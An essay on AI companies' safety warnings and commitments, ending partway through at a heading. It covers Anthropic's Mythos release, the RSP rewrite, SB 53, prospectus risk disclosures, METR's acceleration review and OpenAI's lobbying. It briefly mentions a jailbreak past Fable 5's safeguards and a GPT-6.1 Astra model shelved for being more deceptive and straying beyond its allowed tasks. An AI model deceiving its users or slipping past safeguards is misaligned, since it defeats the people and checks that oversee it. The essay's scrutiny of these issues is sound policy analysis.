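On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They wanted to make sure the banks were protecting themselves against Mythos and similar models. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television. Bessent and Powell may have known more than the public, because Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with the government.

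Two days after the announcement, American software shares fell sharply, which Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) linked to fears about what AI would do to traditional software companies. Security companies' shares also dropped, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. Yet *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*, an article from early June, credits the model with helping to raise the shares of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks by more than 70% each between April and the end of May. Investors seem to have decided that better tools for attackers would increase demand for cyber defence.

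These movements suggest that many investors believed Mythos was powerful, but they do not show that the warning made Anthropic itself more valuable, because its shares were not yet publicly traded.

### From restricted access to general sale

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos-class models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more |
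| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, a version with safeguards; vetted partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody: Anthropic disables both models after a government order |
| Late June | More than 100 American companies and agencies regain Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available worldwide again |
| October | Security teams can apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models |
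| November | Vetted users get Mythos 5.2; the public gets Fable 5.2 |

Fable 5 went on sale nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but safeguards passed risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved from thinking no existing safeguards were good enough to releasing a public version. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune that the company had become more confident in its safeguards.

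The release was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it hoped to offer such models widely once it had better protections. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that it came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to put its best product on the market, and outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had chosen the date because of the safeguards or the share sale.

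Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, the company switched off both models for everyone. It believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same work. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

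In April, Anthropic stressed how far Mythos surpassed other models. In June, with its product off the market, it stressed that what the jailbreak had exposed was ordinary. Both statements could be true, because the first was about the whole model and the second was about one narrow way around its safeguards. Each also suited Anthropic's interests at the time, as DuPont's changing statements about CFCs had suited DuPont's.

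The government lifted its controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

The episode gives some support to Big Technology's argument that warnings are bad for business, since a government that believes a product is dangerous may take it off the market. But it is unclear how much Anthropic's own publicity influenced officials, who might have acted on the jailbreak anyway. They also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so Anthropic, which had warned most loudly, was not their only concern.

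### The charge that fear is marketing

Three weeks after the Mythos announcement, the BBC published *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), which points out that McDonald's does not announce that it has created a burger too delicious to sell. Critics quoted in the article suspect that AI companies exaggerate how powerful their technology is in order to raise share prices, and that talk of apocalypse distracts people from the harm AI already does. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that if people think of AI as almost supernaturally dangerous, they feel powerless and believe that only the companies can protect them.

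Vallor's point is about who gets to make decisions, so it could be right even if fear never led anyone to subscribe. The events of June count somewhat against it, because officials who had taken the danger seriously did not leave it to Anthropic to handle.

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its trucks may burst into flames but that the company can do nothing about it while less careful manufacturers exist. He argues that companies that believe their products could cause catastrophe must stop building them and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He wants them to act like ordinary consumer businesses, which would mean explaining the benefits of their tools, justifying the costs and promising not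 to cause a catastrophe.

Newport's choice leaves out Anthropic's stated reason for building AI, which is that less careful rivals would do so anyway. Ford could end the danger from its trucks by no longer making them, but a danger from AI might remain if one developer gave up. This reason is convenient for an AI company, and a company that gives it still has to show that its involvement improves the outcome. If the danger is real, Newport's remedy would also deprive the public of a warning from people who know the technology well. A reader of his article made a similar point about fossil-fuel companies, which knew that their products were dangerous and hid it.

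Altman made the accusation in a podcast interview. He said that some safety concerns were real, but that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few supposedly trustworthy people. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing the strategy to building a bomb and then selling people a $100 million shelter. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Anthropic offered its partners $100 million worth of use for free. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he stood to gain from making its caution look like salesmanship. His own company also limits unrestricted access to its most capable hacking models to vetted users.

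### Warnings before there was anything to sell

Altman's own warnings are some of the best evidence against the simplest version of the charge. The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers the AI industry, notes that he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded. He had no AI product to advertise at the time. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recounts that in 2023, when OpenAI did have products, he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI alongside Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

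The newsletter also asks why, if fear is such good marketing, most heads of large technology companies play down fears about AI. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, described fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven, and his company's value still rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

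Talking about danger may still help a start-up, even if it would hurt Facebook. Facebook already had customers and mainly needed lawmakers to leave it alone, whereas a new laboratory has to persuade investors and researchers that its work matters. It needs money and staff before it has anything to sell, so it could have this motive even without products. One reader of the newsletter argued that Altman's record fits someone who stressed the danger to win support for OpenAI and dropped the subject once safety became less profitable. Altman did become more optimistic in public as the company grew. The newsletter's author thinks this was mainly due to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allows that Altman may have changed his mind.

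Altman's February 2015 warning is harder to explain as fundraising than those he gave after founding OpenAI. It suggests that he was once sincerely worried, but it is weak evidence of why he or anyone else issued a particular warning ten years later.

### Is there evidence that warnings pay?

The evidence that warnings raise sales or valuations is weak. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, the month after it announced Mythos, and the company filed for its share sale soon afterwards. This timing would make sense if fear attracted investors, but also if they simply wanted to own part of a company with a very capable model.

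Prices are also inconclusive. Mythos Preview cost its restricted group of users five times as much as Opus 4.8. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than the preview. By November the price of Mythos 5.2 had fallen to $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The preview's reputation for danger may have let Anthropic charge more in April, but the preview may also have cost more to run, and by June anyone could buy a comparable model from OpenAI.

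To measure the effect of a warning, a researcher would have to hold the model's capability constant. They could show two groups of corporate buyers the same test results, tell only one group that the developer considered the model too dangerous to release, and compare what each group would pay. The closest real comparison is between Mythos and GPT-5.5, because the two had similar hacking ability but GPT-5.5 went on general sale. This comparison is weak because the models came from different companies and differed in many ways besides the warning.

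The opposite claim, that warnings cost companies money, has only slightly better support. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales before June, and the government's order later cost it more than two further weeks of sales. It has not shown how much money it lost in either interruption, or how much new business the publicity brought in. The delay would be a sign of sincere worry if holding Mythos back cost Anthropic more than it gained, but nobody can say whether it did without those figures.

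### Two delays that advertised less

Anthropic's handling of its first Claude model is better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic says it trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began selling Claude only in March 2023, several months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic did not publicise the model as too dangerous while it waited, so for most of that time the delay could do little for its public reputation. The delay may have impressed staff and investors who knew about it, and more people after Anthropic told the story. The company was also young and might not have been ready to serve many customers, but it still gave up the chance to be first in what became an enormous market.

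Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote the CSET brief that praised this delay as a costly signal. The brief contrasted Anthropic's patience with the rush that followed ChatGPT. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had complained to Toner that the paper could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic research. The board dismissed Altman that month, saying he had not been consistently candid, but he returned within days and Toner left. The quarrel over the paper was only one of several tensions, but it shows that Altman thought a rival's reputation for caution could matter to regulators, which gives any developer a reason to want one.

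Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

Few customers would pay extra for those qualities. A bank might want a model that is dangerously good at finding flaws in software, but not one that misleads its staff. Because the announcement made the product look worse, advertising is a less likely motive than it was for GPT-2 or Mythos. OpenAI could still have hoped to look responsible, or to give a respectable reason for dropping a model that disappointed it in other ways. It soon had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November.

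## Safety policies and share prospectuses: warnings that can be enforced

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it said the model had not met the company's standards. Frontier developers publish some of their standards in safety policies, which describe the dangerous capabilities that would lead them to strengthen safeguards or stop work.

To judge whether a safety policy turns a warning into a commitment, an outsider needs to know what event triggers the promise, what the developer will then do, who can check, and what consequences a breach would have. DuPont's pledge to stop making CFCs failed this test almost completely because its trigger was vague and it had no date.

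### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they might be, with safeguards for each level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

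This was much more definite than DuPont's pledge, because Anthropic named an action and tied it to capabilities it could test for. But Anthropic also ran the tests, interpreted the results and could rewrite the policy. Outsiders learned of several lapses in the policy's first year because Anthropic chose to report them in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and had left out some basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, which could make the model look less capable than it was. The company thought these lapses had posed minimal risk.

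The policy became more flexible. In the same month, Anthropic doubled the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance and committed instead to arguing that a model was far from any dangerous threshold. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its third level of security to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that this level had to stop.

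The policy called for a written case on the risks of misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

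### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are demanding. For example, a developer whose models could greatly speed up research should make a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

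| | Policy of September 2023 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model needs safeguards that are not ready | A model reaches one of several capability thresholds |
| Action | Pause training of more powerful models | Carry out the company's own safety plans; delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Who can check | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic, and in some cases outside reviewers |
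| Price of a breach | Lost trust | Lost trust, and possibly legal penalties for false statements |

Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on the risks of its models. If a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there.

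The chief executive and another senior officer decide whether a risk report is good enough to justify going ahead. If their case depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve. However, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

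Under the new policy, Anthropic therefore gives outsiders better information than under the old one but promises them less. It can still change the policy at any time, as long as it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect, and it issued four more versions by July. One of them, adopted in July, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately well-funded team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The July version requires more expertise from the model, which must be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19.

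### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

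Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this.

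A commenter on the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. The commenter argued that Anthropic could have written it that way if it had been conditional all along. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz adds that people had relied on those promises when making important decisions, and calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

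Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do no good, but that does not answer the critics' complaint, because it could have foreseen competition just as easily in 2023, when it made the promise. For more than two years the promise helped Anthropic look more careful than its rivals, and the company withdrew it without ever having paused. Withdrawing the promise openly was at least better than ignoring it, and seems to have done the company little harm, judging by its valuation three months later.

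### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the general promise to pause with conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety case. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards and Anthropic's are worse.

Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, the situation Anthropic was worried about. GPT-5.5 arrived soon after Mythos, which suggests that even a real lead might be hard to prove. Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little information to know which situation it is in.

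OpenAI has a similar clause in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

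OpenAI thus starts with a requirement that it can loosen if a rival is careless, while Anthropic starts without a promise to delay and takes one on if its rivals are careful or far behind. OpenAI's version is stricter as long as everyone behaves well, but a single competitor's release can trigger the clause. If five rivals each had an independent 10% chance of triggering it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 41%. If every developer had the same clause, one release could loosen the rules for all of them.

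### Checking promises made to the White House

Anthropic published both versions of its policy, so outsiders knew about the change. But outsiders often can't tell whether a company is keeping a promise. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what the companies had done to keep them.

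They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each for all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored at least 60%.

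The companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, or parameters, from theft. They averaged 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. The commitment covered cybersecurity, programmes to detect disloyal insiders, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the companies that scored zero on model weights hardly develop models. A company with a high score might have done the same things without the commitment. Wang and her co-authors recommend that future commitments be more precise and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

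### What California's law adds

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, lets the state punish some broken promises. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

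That is a small sum for the largest developers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A finding that it had lied about safety would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer, who can make it cautious or vague. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate compliance framework, so California does not necessarily enforce everything in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticized the compliance framework as weaker than the policy and said that it contains nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing costly steps the company had taken, including supporting SB 53, delaying Mythos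 and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

Strict enforcement can also discourage developers from making promises. A developer that expects a fine for missing an ambitious target has a reason to keep it out of the document the state enforces. This may be one reason Anthropic has two documents, although the company's explanation is that the law defines catastrophic risk differently.

### Why a prospectus lists so many dangers

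American law imposes larger penalties for misleading investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes its prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and filed publicly on 26 October.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the filing misstated an important fact, or omitted one that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully. Damages roughly cover the fall in the value of the shares, unless the defendants prove that something else caused it.

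This makes it much safer for a company to mention a danger than to leave it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that omitting a risk would cost $5 billion in damages if the harm occurred, while mentioning it would reduce the proceeds of the share sale by $10 million. The company should mention any risk with a probability above 0.2%, so an investor who reads the warning learns only that the company puts the probability above that level.

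Congress created a safe harbour in 1995 to protect companies from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but it does not cover a company's first public offering. Courts may still dismiss a claim over a forecast if specific warnings accompanied it. A company going public therefore has even more reason to include warnings with its forecasts.

Liability gives companies less reason to warn of human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. In September, before Anthropic's prospectus was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and included a mock warning. The real filing was tamer, and Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much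 as possible like a normal business.

The filing is more revealing about AI that helps to build AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of its research, and that people may find those processes hard to understand and control. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports another warning that models may improve faster than the company can develop and test safety measures for them. Yet according to Mowshowitz, the filing also presents such self-improvement as the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Investors could therefore read the same passage as a reason to buy shares as well as a warning of danger.

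In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" one in time, which was more informative than the standard warnings. The law may explain the change. In a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if it has already happened. Whatever the reason, Anthropic would have had no motive to add this if it had always noticed in time.

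None of this obliges Anthropic to be careful. The law punishes a company for misdescribing a danger to investors, but a company that describes the danger accurately can continue the work that creates it.

### The threshold of November 2026

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a second amendment to its filing that it had crossed its safety policy's threshold for automated AI research. Crossing it requires either that Anthropic's models be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the company "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

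Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. Its example is a company whose effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from more computers multiplied by threefold from better methods. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because other limits, such as the supply of chips, may hold progress back. Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

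| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold but that no current model exceeds it |
| 5 November | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled |
| 9 November | Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 has probably not met the threshold |
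| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible, as Zinner notes. The first was about a single model, while the second was based on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A good argument for acting on expectations is that an acceleration shows up in test scores only after the research that caused it. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not identify the future models in its filing or say how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

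Once Anthropic crosses this threshold, the policy requires it to do ambitious security research, test more thoroughly whether its models are safe, and keep records of all critical AI development, which AI will search for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic must also report on this work and have the report reviewed externally. These tasks are substantial, and the company had already started some of them. The policy does not require Anthropic to slow down after crossing the threshold. Its conditional promise to delay could apply to models this capable, but only if its rivals were either far behind or all demonstrably careful. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

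Crossing the threshold was bad news for anyone worried about losing control of AI, but perhaps good news for investors who wanted faster research. Disclosing it is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was willing to make a damaging admission. The company also had a legal reason to update its filing, since METR had published its estimate five days earlier and silence might have looked like an omission. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, which suggests the company was not using the news to advertise.

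### METR's check on Anthropic

METR's estimate came from its *Independent Assessment*, for which four of its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

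On the same day METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with the company's August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Zinner reports that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

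The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such estimates. When a threshold is this hard to measure, even an honest developer has a lot of freedom to decide when it has been crossed. Anthropic's August report also deserves some credit. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but found that this one disclosed a good deal of alarming information that the company could have withheld.

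METR had reviewed another part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not remove anything from it.

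Anthropic removed much more from the November assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about risk. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger.

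Both reasons are plausible, and both leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it needs the company's cooperation. METR did publish conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic shortly before the company's planned share sale, which is evidence that it doesn't write what Anthropic wants. But Anthropic could still decide which evidence the public saw, and can decide whether to invite METR back.

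## From Senate testimony to California's AI bills

Frontier developers write their own safety policies and can change them. Between 2023 and early 2026, lawmakers in Europe and California drafted binding rules. Each company had to say which parts it would accept, so outsiders could compare its warnings with its lobbying.

### Altman asks for a licensing agency

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) proposed that the government consider requiring licences or registration for models above a capability threshold.

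Altman was more specific in person. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three reforms in plain English, Altman suggested an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself, and independent audits. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, did not think a new agency was necessary and wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

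The licensing proposal required little sacrifice from OpenAI. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do then, so OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4. Congress would also have had to create the licensing agency first, which it had not done by early 2026. A company that was not worried about the risks but wanted to look responsible could have made the same proposal.

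Licensing might even have helped OpenAI by keeping out competitors. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry who also testified, warned the senators about regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated firms instead of the public. He feared requirements that only big companies could meet. Altman had just raised a similar concern. He said that "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google, and that Congress should not slow start-ups or open-source projects.

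Exempting small companies would not entirely remove the problem, because the start-up that most threatens OpenAI is one trying to build a model above the threshold. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that having few companies at the frontier had benefits as well as dangers, since regulators would have fewer to watch. This is reasonable, but such a market would also suit OpenAI very well. Marcus told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting next to him.

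### A threat to leave Europe

Eight days later, in London, Altman criticised the European Union's AI Act, which was much closer to passing. The draft might have classed general-purpose models such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which would have brought extra safety requirements. Altman said OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*).

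The next day Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, wrote that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). Sacks used the same word about Amodei three years later. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, told Reuters that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements, its systems were not fit for the European market. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

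The Decoder (2023) argued that Altman had only stated the obvious, since a company that cannot obey a country's law has to stop selling there. His remark was literally a forecast, but he made it while lawmakers were still revising the text, and he told them which part he objected to. DW reports that he also called the draft "overregulating" and said he had heard that it would be pulled back. European officials could therefore reasonably take his remark as a bargaining threat that they would lose ChatGPT unless they changed the law.

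Such a threat is credible only if compliance is impossible or would cost the company more than the market is worth. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the European market is worth 10 to a company and obeying the law would cost it 3. Leaving would mean giving up 10 to save 3, so the company would stay even if it had threatened to leave. Because the company knows its costs better than lawmakers do, it has a reason to call an expensive rule impossible.

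The threat can work even if lawmakers mostly disbelieve it. If they think there is a 20% chance that the company would have to leave, and its service is worth 30 to their citizens, the expected loss from keeping the rule is 6. They should drop the rule if its benefits are worth less than that.

Altman's quick retreat suggests OpenAI had no serious plan to leave. It does not prove he was bluffing, because he had said only that OpenAI would leave if it could not comply. But the remark made it easier for officials to dismiss similar warnings from OpenAI later.

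### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

OpenAI had been lobbying on the AI Act for almost a year before Altman's remark. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses documents that *Time* obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

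In the paper, OpenAI also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It thought labelling AI-generated content would be enough. It wanted permission to make quick safety updates to a model without waiting for a new official assessment, and exemptions for some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting job descriptions.

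OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not class general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it omitted the amendment OpenAI had opposed. It gave the makers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties that included assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told *Time* that it had supported this separate category.

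The threat to leave probably had little effect on this result, because parliamentary committees had backed the new category on 11 May, before Altman spoke in London. The earlier lobbying may have mattered more, but Microsoft and Google were making similar arguments. They wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that applied AI to risky tasks. Those companies are often smaller than the ones that build the models.

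OpenAI's paper does not flatly contradict Altman's testimony, since a person could believe both that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that much stronger models would need licences. Some of the paper's requests, such as faster safety updates, were sensible. But Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now, who read the paper for *Time*, pointed to a more awkward inconsistency. OpenAI called its own safety measures industry-leading, yet it resisted when officials tried to make such measures a legal minimum.

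### SB 1047 and its thresholds

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill to prevent AI catastrophes. According to the California State Senate, its co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. All three groups advocate for AI rules but do not build or sell AI.

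The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train, as well as some models adapted from existing ones. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down any model they controlled. A catastrophe meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the state attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

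### What Anthropic asked for

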